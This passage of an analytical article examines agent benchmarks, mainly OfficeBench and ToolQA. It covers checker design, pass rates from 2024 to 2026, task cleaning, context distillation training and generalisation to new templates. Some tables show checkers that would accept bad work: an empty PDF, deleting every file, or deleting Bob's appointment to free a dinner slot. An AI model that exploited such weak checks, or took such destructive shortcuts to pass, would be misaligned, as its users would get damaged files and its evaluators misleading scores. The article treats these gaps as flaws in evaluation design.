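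Even tasks that annotators wrote separately can require much the same procedure. One published task is to add Bob's exam score to a spreadsheet, and another is to change Carol's midterm score in a spreadsheet. In both cases the agent reads the file, works out which cell to use and writes to it, so the two are near-duplicates by Keren and colleagues' measure. Still, comparing OfficeBench with ToolQA by size probably understates OfficeBench's range of procedures, because most of ToolQA's 1,530 questions come from 117 templates.

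### Three kinds of checker

Wang and colleagues use three methods of checking and choose between them task by task.

Exact matching compares the agent's output with a correct version prepared by the annotators. For Bob's exam score, the checker compares the whole spreadsheet. For Carol's midterm score, it checks only that the cell in row 21, column 2 contains 98.

Fuzzy matching checks only for the essential facts. When the task is to add a meeting to Bob's calendar, the checker searches the calendar file for the start time, the end time and the word "meeting". The agent can add a location or a longer title without failing.

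Execution-based evaluation runs a short program that tests whether the result meets certain conditions. It suits tasks with many right answers, such as finding a time when Bob and Tom can have dinner together. The published checker for that task has three conditions, all of which must hold:

- `no_overlap("Bob.ics")`: no events in Bob's calendar overlap.
- `no_overlap("Tom.ics")`: no events in Tom's calendar overlap.
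- `common_event("Bob.ics", "Tom.ics", event="dinner")`: the dinner is in both calendars.

Suppose Bob is busy until 6 pm and Tom is busy from 8 pm. The agent lists the events in both calendars, chooses a time, creates an event for each person and submits. Four possible outcomes show how the conditions combine.

| What the agent does | Bob's calendar has no overlap | Tom's calendar has no overlap | Dinner in both | Result |
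|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books 6:30 to 7:30 for both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Books 5:30 to 6:30 for both | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Books 6:30 to 7:30 for Bob only | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| Deletes Bob's appointment, then books 5:30 to 6:30 for both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |

The checker correctly accepts any free time and catches the two most likely mistakes, but it also accepts the last outcome, in which Bob loses an appointment. The printed conditions also don't mention a date or a reasonable hour, so a dinner at 3 a.m. would pass.

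### Bad work that passes

Several other published checkers test much less than the task requires. The table describes each printed check and gives an unsatisfactory result that it would accept.

| Task | What the checker tests | Bad work that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an image of a notification in a PDF | A file named `notification.pdf` exists | An empty PDF with that name |
| Delete last month's result files | `April.docx` no longer exists | Deleting every file in the folder |
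| Copy only the user's own car into a new spreadsheet | The file contains "Civic" and not "BMW" | The word "Civic" without the car's details |
| Assign each student at random to one of five classes | One cell contains a number from 1 to 5 | A class for one student and none for the rest |

Wang and colleagues say they left a few arguments out of the printed checkers to save space, so the released code may be stricter. A missing argument could specify the date of the dinner or extend the class check to more cells. It is less likely to make the PDF check test whether the summary is accurate, because the function used there, `file_exist`, tests whether a file exists.

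This can raise an agent's score even when the agent isn't cheating. It might misread the notification and write a summary with the wrong date, and the checker would still count the task as a success. The pass rate can therefore include tasks where the agent produced the right kind of file with the wrong contents.

Checkers can also reject good work. If an agent gives Bob's meeting the right times but calls it "Catch-up", the checker's search for the word "meeting" fails. Comparing a whole file with a prepared version carries the same risk.

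The paper does not compare the checkers' results with the judgements of people who had read the files, so it gives no rate for wrongful acceptances or wrongful rejections. Human testers passed 93.3% of the time, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the testers' own mistakes, which is some evidence that wrongful rejections are uncommon. The testers' scores don't show how common wrongful acceptances are, because people who do a task properly will seldom expose a check that is too easy.

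### Results in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested eight models. The table gives pass rates for four of them, including the best proprietary model and the best open one, and for two computer science graduate students.

| Agent | One application (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 60.0 | 21.4 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 50.6 | 11.6 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.8 | 41.1 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
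| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.9 | 32.6 | 7.1 | 26.0 |
| Human testers | 96.0 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 |

The human figures probably come from a sample of the tasks. No whole number of successes out of 93 tasks gives 96.0%, and the figures for the other two categories don't match a whole number of successes either. A sample of 25 tasks from each category would fit exactly, with 24, 24 and 22 successes. In one error, a tester who was asked to email an invitation and make a poster made the poster but forgot the email.

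The models did about as well on two-application tasks as on one-application tasks, and Llama 3 did slightly better on them. Pass rates fell sharply on three-application tasks. This is surprising, since these are two-application tasks with something added. GPT-4o passed 21.4% of them, but would have passed about 39% (60.0% × 64.5%) if the addition were only as hard as a separate one-application task.

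The calculation is rough because it treats success on the two parts as independent, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Longer runs give an agent more chances to lose track of what it has read or to stop early. The checker for an extended task may also have more conditions, all of which must be met. Faulty tasks could contribute if they are more common in this group. The published results do not separate these causes.

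Wang and colleagues describe three typical failures but do not count them, so, unlike with ToolQA, readers cannot compare how often each occurs.

- **Repeated operations.** The agent reads a spreadsheet successfully, then reads it again and again until the run ends.
- **Invented operations.** The agent calls an operation that the open application does not have, although the prompt lists the ones it does have.
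- **Poor planning across applications.** The agent tries to edit a PDF directly, when the PDF application can only read and convert files.

To edit a PDF, the agent has to convert it to a Word document, switch to Word, make the change and convert the document back. While the PDF application is open, the prompt briefly describes what Word is for but does not list its operations, so the agent has to plan around operations it cannot yet see. Bad planning can look the same as inventing an operation, because both end in a call that the application rejects, but the two need different remedies. An agent that invents operations needs to keep to the list, while one that plans badly needs to know what the other applications can do.

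### Tasks that could not be completed

Flawed tasks and tools, rather than the agents, caused some of the 2024 failures. Alakuijala and colleagues reviewed the tasks and found errors in the files, incorrect checkers, descriptions that did not match the expected answers, and ambiguous or incomplete instructions. The tools also made errors. For example, the OCR tool sometimes misread text in images.

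The team repaired tasks by rewriting the description or changing the checker. A common problem was that the checker required a format that the task had not mentioned. The team removed 14 tasks that it could not repair, because the source files were faulty or the tools were inadequate, and kept 286.

If those 14 tasks were impossible, no agent could have scored more than 95.3% on the original benchmark. The practical limit for a careful agent was probably lower, since the team does not say how many of the remaining tasks needed repair. GPT-4o's pass rate later nearly doubled in the team's set-up, but the cleaner tasks were only one of several changes.

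Kang and colleagues removed many more tasks. They excluded every task that required OCR, because text recognition quality could have distorted their results, as well as ambiguous tasks. This left 187 tasks, 92 for training and 95 for testing. Repairing tasks preserves more of the benchmark but changes what some of them require, while excluding tasks narrows the test, so neither approach produces scores that are directly comparable with those from 2024.

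The faults may also have spread beyond OfficeBench, since *OdysseyBench* (2025) derives 300 of its longer tasks from it.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent models pass most of the tasks that remain after cleaning. Kang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 passed 76.8% of their 95 test tasks. In September 2026, Min, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on the same split, running every task three times (*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*).

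| Applications | Test tasks | Average pass rate (%) | Passed in all three runs (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 7.6 |
| Two | 22 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 10.9 |
| Three | 31 | 67.7 | 58.1 | 16.2 |
| All | 95 | 82.1 | 75.8 | 11.2 |

The five-point gap between the two models is not much larger than the variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across its three runs.

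The gap between GPT-4o's 47.0% in 2024 and these scores is much larger. The cleaned set's higher proportion of one-application tasks explains little of it, because GPT-4o would have scored only about 49% on the new mix if its pass rate in each category had stayed the same. The rest of the improvement must come from better models, the removal of OCR and ambiguous tasks, and changes to the harness. Nobody has run GPT-4o on the same 95 tasks and harness that Min and colleagues used, so how much each contributed is unknown.

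Three-application tasks remain the hardest, but adding an application now lowers the pass rate less than it did. By the same rough calculation as before, GPT-5.6 Luna would pass 76% of three-application tasks if adding an application were like adding a separate one-application task. It passed 67.7%, a shortfall of about 8 points, compared with 17 for GPT-4o. The size of the change is uncertain because the group has only 31 tasks.

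Min and colleagues also provide evidence on why these tasks are harder. They mainly studied what happens when an agent's record of its run becomes too long and the harness has to shorten it. In one condition, the harness kept only the most recent part of the record.

| Applications | Full history (%) | Recent history only (%) | Average steps, full history | Average steps, recent history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
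| One | 92.9 | 81.7 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Two | 81.8 | 56.1 | 10.9 | 28.2 |
| Three | 67.7 | 39.8 | 16.2 | 37.0 |

Losing the early history hurt performance far more when a task involved several applications. An agent that reads a spreadsheet, books a meeting and then writes an email may need names from the spreadsheet for the email, after the harness has discarded them. It can open the spreadsheet again, which would help explain why the number of steps more than doubled. When the harness replaced old history with a carefully written summary, the pass rate on three-application tasks recovered to 65.6%. OfficeBench therefore tests whether agents can carry information from one application to another, not only whether they can complete longer tasks.

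Even so, the tasks are short. With the full history, GPT-5.6 Luna took 11 steps on average and its input peaked at about 7,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a later benchmark whose tasks take people about two hours on average, describes OfficeBench's tasks as "bounded operation chains" in a simulated office. So a high pass rate on OfficeBench is evidence that an agent can combine a few familiar applications in a small, tidy set of files. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can do an afternoon's work in an office where the relevant document may be one of thousands.

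## Training one agent on each benchmark: known templates, new templates and unique tasks

Alakuijala and colleagues trained one agent on ToolQA and another on OfficeBench, using the same method and the same starting model, Llama 3.1 70B. They first posted the study in February 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They tested the ToolQA agent on known templates with new values and, in a separate experiment, on new templates. They tested the OfficeBench agent on unique tasks. They did not test either agent on the other benchmark, so the results only cover generalisation within each benchmark.

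### Moving hints from the prompt into the model

Developers often adapt an agent to unfamiliar tools by adding hints to its prompt. The prompt gets longer with every hint, and the model has to process all of it at each step. Alakuijala and colleagues compare such an agent to a person with amnesia who depends on written notes. They wanted an agent that behaves as if it had the hints after they are removed from the prompt.

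The technique, called context distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the hints. In the first round, the teacher works through the training tasks with documentation for the tools each task needs, plus "best practices", which are explanations and examples of tool use. The student then learns to produce the teacher's actions from the task and the history alone.

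A language model writes one token at a time, and for each position it gives every possible token a probability. Let *P*ᵢ be the teacher's probabilities for token *i* of an action, given the task, the history, the hints and the tokens so far. Let *Q*ᵢ be the student's probabilities at the same position without the hints. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = Σᵢ KL(*P*ᵢ ‖ *Q*ᵢ), where KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

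averaged over the recorded steps. The second sum runs over all tokens *v*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose an agent has just calculated a flight's delay in Python, and the hint is to print values before answering. The teacher, which sees the hint, gives "print" a probability of 0.9 and "finish" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7 without it. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It falls to zero if the student learns to give "print" 0.9 without seeing the hint.

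Training the student on the tokens the teacher chose is simpler but discards the teacher's probabilities for other tokens. The team tried this simpler method, using only runs in which the teacher had solved the task, and got slightly worse results.

### Correcting the agent's own mistakes

A student that only imitates its teacher gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher seldom makes them. The second and third rounds therefore start from the student's runs:

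1. The latest agent attempts every training task without hints.
2. The researchers look through the failures and describe each recurring mistake.
3. Another language model uses these descriptions to find the steps where each mistake occurs.
4. At each of those steps, the team adds a corrective hint to the end of the prompt and samples several new actions.
5. The student learns to produce those actions without the hint.

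The mistakes in the second round included forgetting to print a value, leaving duplicates in a list and passing the wrong arguments to a tool. Some persisted into the third round, when the team also found agents misinterpreting certain columns.

| Round | ToolQA: types of mistake | ToolQA: steps corrected | OfficeBench: types of mistake | OfficeBench: steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 99 | 12 | 66 |
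| 3 | 21 | 68 | 12 | 30 |

The two rounds needed only 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The researchers wrote the hints themselves, though they estimate that an ordinary machine-learning engineer could do it.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) goes further in training the student on its own behaviour. The student writes the whole response without the hints, and training compares its probabilities with the teacher's along that response. The method also reverses the divergence to KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), which mainly penalises the student for tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. In the second and third rounds of *Memento No More*, by contrast, the student's runs supply the situations and a hinted model supplies the actions to learn.

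### Results by round

Alakuijala and colleagues used 60% of the ToolQA questions for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. For OfficeBench, they used 67%, 3% and 30%. The table gives success rates on the test tasks, averaged over three trials except for GPT-4o, which had one. "Tuned hints" means a single prompt with documentation and best practices for the whole benchmark. The team revised this prompt separately for each model until the model's performance on the training tasks stopped improving.

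| Agent | ToolQA, known templates (%) | OfficeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, tool documentation only | 61.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama, tuned hints | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, tuned hints | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o, tuned hints | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Trained Llama, round 1 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| Trained Llama, round 2 | 95.7 | 87.3 |
| Trained Llama, round 3 | 97.9 | 90.3 |

After one round, the trained agents did better without hints at test time than the same model did with a long prompt. They still scored below their teachers, which got 96.9% on ToolQA and 89.1% on OfficeBench when given only the hints relevant to each task. By the third round, both agents scored about one point higher than their teachers. This is possible because the corrections contain information that the original hints lacked.

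Training also made the agents more efficient. They used only 7–10% as many input tokens as the prompted models and ran three to four times as fast as untrained Llama. Their scores on two standard tests of programming and school mathematics showed no sign of decline.

### Why the main ToolQA test contains no new templates

The 1,076 questions in the cleaned ToolQA set come from 100 templates, with about 11 questions each. Alakuijala and colleagues divided the questions so that every template appears in the training, validation and test sets. The main test therefore measures only whether the agent can handle new values in known templates. For example, the agent may train on six questions about the highest coffee price between two dates and then be tested on three more with different dates.

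A purely random division would have had almost the same effect. A question has a 40% chance of staying out of a training set that contains 60% of the questions. The probability that all 11 questions from a template stay out is about

0.4¹¹ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%.

With 100 templates, only about one random split in 240 would leave any template out of training, so researchers who want to test an agent on new templates have to hold them out deliberately.

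The main test is still informative for some uses. If a company's staff keep asking the same kinds of question about the same tables, an agent that answers 98% of them correctly is valuable. But the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would answer a new kind of question.

### Holding out whole templates

Alakuijala and colleagues tested this by splitting the templates themselves, again with 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. The held-out templates use the same six data sources, so the agent knows the tables and has been given documentation for the tools or has practised using them, but it has not seen these kinds of question in training.

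| Agent | Known templates (%) | New templates (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tool documentation only | 61.0 | 58.3 | −2.7 |
| Llama, tuned hints | 88.4 | 74.7 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, tuned hints | 87.5 | 74.6 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, tuned hints | 92.8 | 87.1 | −5.7 |
| Trained Llama, round 1 | 91.8 | 79.7 | −12.1 |
| Trained Llama, round 2 | 95.7 | 85.8 | −9.9 |
| Trained Llama, round 3 | 97.9 | 86.4 | −11.5 |

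After three rounds, the trained agent failed 2.1% of questions from known templates and 13.6% of those from new ones, more than six times the rate. On new templates, it still scored 11.7 points higher than the same model with tuned hints, so training had taught it something that applied beyond the questions it practised on. GPT-4o did slightly better than the trained agent on new templates, after trailing it on known ones.

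Part of the drop may have occurred because the held-out templates were harder. The difference in difficulty was probably small, since the score of Llama with documentation alone, which had not been trained on any template, fell by only 2.7 points. The trained agent failed only 2.1% of questions in the main test. Even if all those failures were on the 30% of templates that were later held out, it would have answered about 93% of questions from those templates correctly after training on them. Without that training, it answered 86.4% correctly, so at least half of the 11.5-point drop seems to come from the templates being new.

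The second round of correction improved results on new templates much more than the third did. The second round raised success by 3.9 points on known templates and 6.1 on new ones, while the third added another 2.2 points on known templates but only 0.6 on new ones. This may be because the later corrections were narrower. In the main experiment, each type of mistake accounted for an average of 6.6 corrected steps in the second round and 3.2 in the third, although that drop could also reflect the smaller number of mistakes left to correct.

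The losses were concentrated in three of the six sources.

| Source | Trained agent, known templates (%) | Trained agent, new templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Agenda | 96.0 | 75.0 |
| Yelp | 98.9 | 80.0 |
| Airbnb | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| Flight | 98.3 | 73.3 |
| Coffee | 99.5 | 96.6 |

The templates that Zhuang and colleagues published suggest why. Many coffee templates are close variants of one another. A method for finding the highest price between two dates needs little change to find the lowest price or the range. Most of the easy Airbnb templates require looking up one column of one listing, such as its price, room type or minimum stay. The flight templates are more varied. They include the average speed of a flight, the number of flights diverted on a day and the minutes a plane spent taxiing after landing, and each involves different columns or a different calculation.

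A new template can therefore involve almost the same job as an old one or a substantially different one. To judge how much novelty the 86.4% average represents, readers need to know which templates were held out.

The number of held-out templates is also small. The flight results are consistent with 60 test questions, or six templates of ten questions each, so a single template accounts for about 17 points of the flight score. DeepSeek-V3's Airbnb score fell from 83.0% to 49.7%, while the scores of GPT-4o and of Llama with tuned hints fell by less than four points. Failing every question from two Airbnb templates would be enough to cause DeepSeek-V3's drop. A different random choice of templates might have changed the averages by several points.

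### Prompts can overfit templates

Overfitting occurs when a system learns details that help on its training examples but not on others. People usually associate it with training a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but hints can also cause it without changing the weights.

We can measure this by comparing the two untrained Llama agents, which differ only in whether the prompt contains best practices. On known templates, the added hints raised success from 61.0% to 88.4%, a gain of 27.4 points. On new templates, they raised it from 58.3% to 74.7%, a gain of 16.4 points. About 60% of the benefit carried over, assuming the team prepared the prompt for the second test using only the training templates, consistent with its practice of tuning hints on training tasks.

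| Source | Gain from hints, known templates (points) | Gain from hints, new templates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| Agenda | 14.3 | −12.5 |
| Yelp | 30.0 | 12.2 |
| Airbnb | 36.6 | 30.5 |
| Flight | 38.9 | 23.3 |
| Coffee | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Average | 27.4 | 16.4 |

On new templates for the diary questions in Agenda, adding the hints lowered Llama's score from 62.5% with the documentation alone to 50.0%. Only seven Agenda templates remained after cleaning, so the researchers had few from which to write general advice, and the test contained only two or three. Advice that suits one kind of diary question, such as how to phrase a location, might have misled the agent on another. For DBLP, however, the hints helped at least as much on new templates as on known ones.

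Alakuijala and colleagues named some of the mistakes they corrected during training, and the names suggest how specific a hint can be. "Yelp appointment" appears to match a single template, "Does {NAME} require appointment…?". "Flights diverted" appears to match "How many flights were diverted on {FLIGHTDATE}?", and "Taxi in printing" matches a question about how many minutes a flight took to taxi in. A hint that explains how the Yelp table records appointments will help with every question about appointments and probably nothing else, whereas a reminder to print values could help with any question.

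These corrections were for the trained agent, not the untrained models' prompts. But the researchers developed the corrections and the prompts in the same way, by inspecting failures and adding hints that fixed them. An agent can learn an overly specific hint through training or follow one in a prompt, which is consistent with the similar drops for the trained and prompted versions of Llama.

Studies of automatically optimised prompts have found the same problem. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) distinguishes the empirical risk *R̂*(*p*) of a prompt *p*, which is its average error on the training examples, from the population risk *R*(*p*), which is its expected error on new ones. Choosing a prompt for its low *R̂*(*p*) does not guarantee a low *R*(*p*), especially when there are few examples. For the held-out ToolQA test, the number of training templates, about 60, matters more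 than the number of training questions, because the hundreds of questions made from those templates add much less variety.

*TextReg* (2026) attributes overfitting in optimised prompts to the way they grow longer and accumulate narrow rules drawn from particular examples. Its experiments mainly use reasoning problems that a model answers in one turn, so they don't directly show how prompts for tool-using agents behave. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt's advantage on one benchmark often disappears on another. It attributes this to a mismatch between the kind of edit and the kind of task.

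*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) optimised prompts for agents on one task in a game environment, then tried them on others. Prompts from the more complex tasks transferred best, because they contained advice about recovering from navigation errors and coordinating several steps, which every task needed. Prompts optimised on a task called PutNext helped on other tasks, but no prompt from another task raised success on PutNext above 15%. So whether a hint carries over depends on both the hint and the new task.

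### Whether unique tasks are harder to generalise to

Alakuijala and colleagues write that OfficeBench's unique tasks make generalisation harder than ToolQA's templates do. They also point out that OfficeBench always tests agents on unseen tasks. The trained agents' scores on ToolQA's known templates (97.9%) and on OfficeBench (90.3%) fit this claim. But the ToolQA agent scored only 86.4% on new templates, lower than the OfficeBench agent's score.

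OfficeBench's unique tasks were easier than ToolQA's held-out templates, which suggests that uniqueness is not the main source of difficulty. However, the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the scores to confirm this.

| | ToolQA, known templates | ToolQA, new templates | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Questions about data | Questions about data | Reading and changing office files |
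| Training tasks | About 650 | Roughly 600 | About 190 |
| Distinct patterns in training | 100 | About 60 | Up to 190 |
| What the checker examines | The submitted answer | The submitted answer | Mostly the final files |
| Llama, tool documentation only (%) | 61.0 | 58.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama, tuned hints (%) | 88.4 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| Trained Llama, round 3 (%) | 97.9 | 86.4 | 90.3 |

The difference in training sets could affect the comparison in either direction. The OfficeBench agent had less than a third as many tasks to learn from, but it saw more distinct jobs than the ToolQA agent in the held-out test, because each task was written separately. Unique tasks may therefore make a test harder but improve a training set, since practising 190 different jobs encourages an agent to learn general procedures more than practising 60 jobs ten times each. The number of distinct jobs is actually lower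 than 190, because many three-application tasks extend two-application ones.

The checkers also affect the scores. ToolQA can reject a correct number with the wrong rounding, while some OfficeBench checkers accept a file with the right name and the wrong contents. These checking errors alone might explain a difference of a few points between the benchmarks.

Comparing each student with its teacher on the same test tasks reduces the influence of domain and checkers. After the first round, before the corrections, the ToolQA student was 5.1 points behind its teacher and the OfficeBench student was 6.3 points behind. Moving the hints into the model therefore worked almost as well for OfficeBench's unique tasks as for ToolQA's known templates. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers started from different levels, but it gives little sign that uniqueness was a major obstacle.

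The success of hints on OfficeBench is even stronger evidence that the tasks have something in common. Adding best-practice hints raised untrained Llama's score from 14.6% to 81.3% on tasks that the researchers had not used to tune the hints, so the hints must have contained advice that applied to many different tasks.

Some of that advice probably concerned the harness. With documentation alone, Llama 3.1 scored lower than the 27.3% that the older Llama 3 70B achieved in the harness Wang and colleagues built, even though their version still contained the faulty tasks. This suggests that the new harness had conventions the model did not know. Once the model learned these from the hints, it could apply them to every task. Learning a harness's conventions is generalisation, but it is easier than learning to plan unfamiliar office work.

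The trained agent scored similarly on tasks requiring one application (89.2%), two (92.6%) and three (89.2%). With documentation alone, Llama had scored 29.0% on one-application tasks and 1.1% on three-application tasks. Training therefore taught the agent to carry out sequences of steps across several applications, although related tasks in the training set may have helped.

The OfficeBench result shows that an agent trained on about 190 tasks in a simulated office can complete about nine in ten other tasks there with familiar tools. To find out whether having unique tasks in itself makes generalisation harder, researchers would need to keep the tools, data and checkers the same. They could train one agent on 600 questions from 60 templates and another on 600 questions that each follow a different pattern, then test both on the same new patterns. If the second agent did better, varied training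 questions would be more useful than repeated patterns.

### The case for templates

Templates can still be useful to benchmark builders. Zhuang and colleagues chose them because writing good questions by hand is slow, and questions written entirely by a language model may be impossible to answer from the data. Templates let people check 117 patterns instead of 1,430 separate questions.

Wang and colleagues had to choose a checking method for each of their 300 tasks, which takes more work and leaves more places for errors than writing one answer program per template. A faulty program can spoil every question from its template, but correcting it fixes them all.

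Templates also make failures easier to interpret. An agent that fails a unique task may lack the skill or may have just slipped. If it fails all ten questions from the same template, it probably doesn't know the procedure, but if it fails only one, it probably knows the procedure and applies it unreliably. Builders can also use templates to generate new questions once the old ones have been published, as Shen and colleagues did with ToolQA.

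ToolQA's greatest advantage for studying generalisation is that researchers can control what changes between training and testing. For example, they could train an agent on the easy question about the highest coffee price on one date and test it on the hard version, which covers a period.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow required procedures, does this more systematically. It classifies 12 test templates by their relationship to 15 training templates. For four of them, the training set contains a shorter, simpler version of the procedure. In one of these four, the agent makes several calls, chooses between two tools for each result, then combines the outcomes with a fourth tool. Other test templates have no simpler version in training but share elements with the training templates, such as branches or nested loops. One test template requires tools that don't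 appear in training.

This design shows whether an agent fails because a procedure is longer, because it combines familiar elements in a new way, or because it requires an unfamiliar tool. A single average over OfficeBench's unique tasks cannot separate these causes. The same approach would make ToolQA more informative if researchers held out whole templates and reported the results for each one.

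## How shared tools and the size of the tool pool affect difficulty

Besides its template, a task's difficulty depends on how many tools the agent sees, how many the task needs, and how many of those it shares with other tasks. These three factors can vary separately. A question that needs two tools can come with documentation for nine, and two tasks that need five tools each may share all five or only one.

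ToolQA and OfficeBench differ in all three respects. The table describes the versions that Alakuijala and colleagues used to train their agents.

| | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the pool | 9 | 20, in six applications |
| Tools a task needs | Two for Agenda, five for DBLP, four for each of the other sources | Tools from one, two or three applications |
| Tools that tasks share | All or almost none, depending on the source | Varies from task to task |

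In ToolQA, questions about Yelp, Airbnb, flights and coffee all use the same four tools, which load a table, filter it, read a column and submit the answer. DBLP and Agenda questions share only the submission tool with them. OfficeBench tasks don't fall into groups that use the same tools. One task may need Excel, another Excel and Email, and another PDF, Calendar and Email.

Tasks that need more tools are also more likely to share a tool with other tasks. If OfficeBench tasks drew their applications at random from the six available, two one-application tasks would share an application one time in six, while two three-application tasks would share at least one 19 times in 20. An agent has therefore probably had more relevant practice for a three-application task, which partly offsets the extra work.

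### More tools and instructions than the task needs

Alakuijala and colleagues ran the untrained Llama model with a single-task prompt, which contained only material relevant to the task, and with a combined prompt, which contained material for the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Material in the prompt | Single-task prompt (%) | Combined prompt (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA | Tool documentation | 66.1 | 61.0 | 5.1 |
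| ToolQA | Documentation and best practices | 96.9 | 88.4 | 8.5 |
| OfficeBench | Tool documentation | 17.2 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| OfficeBench | Documentation and best practices | 89.1 | 81.3 | 7.8 |

With best practices included, combining the prompts raised the failure rate from 3.1% to 11.6% on ToolQA and from 10.9% to 18.7% on OfficeBench. The rates rose even though the team had tuned the combined prompts on training tasks. With documentation alone, the 2.6-point loss on OfficeBench is small enough to be due to variation between trials.

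Success rates on ToolQA differ greatly between sources, which the averages don't show. The next table gives Llama's success rates with documentation alone. The DBLP figure in the third column is calculated from the overall average and the other five scores.

| Source | Tools needed | Documentation for those tools (%) | Documentation for all nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 5 | about 91 | 61.0 |
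| Agenda | 2 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Yelp | 4 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| Airbnb | 4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| Flight | 4 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Coffee | 4 | 85.4 | 83.1 |

Nearly all the loss came from DBLP, whose questions need graph tools that no other source uses. Irrelevant tools made little or no difference for the other five sources.

Adding best practices to the combined prompt raised the DBLP score to 96.0%. On Agenda, however, Llama scored 100% when its prompt contained only the best practices for that source, and 73.8% when it contained those for all six sources. This drop accounts for about half of the total loss with best practices. The extra tools are unlikely to be the cause, because they had not lowered the Agenda score when the prompt contained only documentation. Llama probably had trouble finding or following the relevant advice among the instructions for other sources.

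The single-task prompts also helped the agent identify the right source or application. The agent learns from the Airbnb hints that the task is about accommodation data, and the OfficeBench prompts contain documentation only for the applications the task requires. With a combined prompt, the agent has to work this out itself, so the losses reflect that difficulty as well as the difficulty of using a long prompt.

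A pool of nine or 20 tools adds little difficulty for a model already trained to use them. The trained agents had access to the full pool without any documentation and scored slightly higher than single-task prompting. Alakuijala and colleagues also describe GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as struggling with the combined prompts, but did not test those models with single-task prompts, so it is unknown how much the combined prompts lowered their scores.

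### Showing one application at a time

The original OfficeBench harness shows the agent only the operations of the open application. Wang and colleagues compared this with a prompt that listed the operations of every application.

| Model | Operations shown | One application (%) | Two or three applications (%) | All tasks (%) | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Open application | 64.5 | 39.1 | 47.0 | 1,440 |
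| GPT-4o | All | 63.4 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 2,178 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open application | 39.8 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 1,181 |
| Llama 3 70B | All | 29.0 | 24.2 | 25.6 | 1,630 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching between applications works better and attribute this to shorter prompts and fewer possible actions. But the overall differences are small. With switching, GPT-4o passed eight more of the 300 tasks and Llama 3 passed five more.

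Llama 3 did better on multi-application tasks with the full list (24.15%) than with switching (21.74%). It benefited from switching only on one-application tasks, where there is least need to switch. One possible explanation is that an agent that can see Word's operations while working on a PDF finds it easier to plan the conversions needed to edit the file. But GPT-4o did better on multi-application tasks with switching, and Llama 3's difference amounts to five tasks out of 207, so it could easily be chance.

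Showing one application at a time had a clearer effect on prompt length, cutting the tokens per step by 34% for GPT-4o and 28% for Llama 3. The reduction over a whole task is probably smaller, because each switch between applications takes a step. The token counts exclude runs that ended because of repetition or the 50-step limit.

Switching gives the agent less help than a single-task prompt does, because the agent still has to decide which application it needs before it gets a short list of operations. This may be why switching improved GPT-4o's score by only 2.7 points.

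### Pools of thousands of tools

Documentation for 20 tools fits easily in a prompt, but documentation for 10,000 does not. ToolBench, the benchmark introduced with *ToolLLM*, has a pool of this size, so an agent needs a way to search it.

*ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on ToolBench, first within the tools for one level of difficulty and then across the tools for all levels. The table shows how well each method's top result matched the tools needed for the hardest requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

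| Search method | Tools for one level | Tools for all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| Similarity of meaning (EmbSim) | 53.0 | 18.0 |
| Search model trained on ToolBench (ToolRetriever) | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Agent that writes its own searches (ToolOmni) | 84.4 | 78.9 |

Enlarging the pool severely lowered the scores of the two simple methods but had little effect on the trained search model. How much a larger pool adds to the difficulty therefore depends heavily on how the agent finds its tools. These scores measure only the search, and an agent that finds the right tool can still misuse it.

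Agents can also be given advice about a tool only when they need it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, built ExpG, which reviews an agent's past calls to each tool, summarises common problems and good practice, and gives the agent this guidance when it uses the tool again. ExpG raised the scores of GPT-5 nano, a small model, by 4 to 11 points on three benchmarks.

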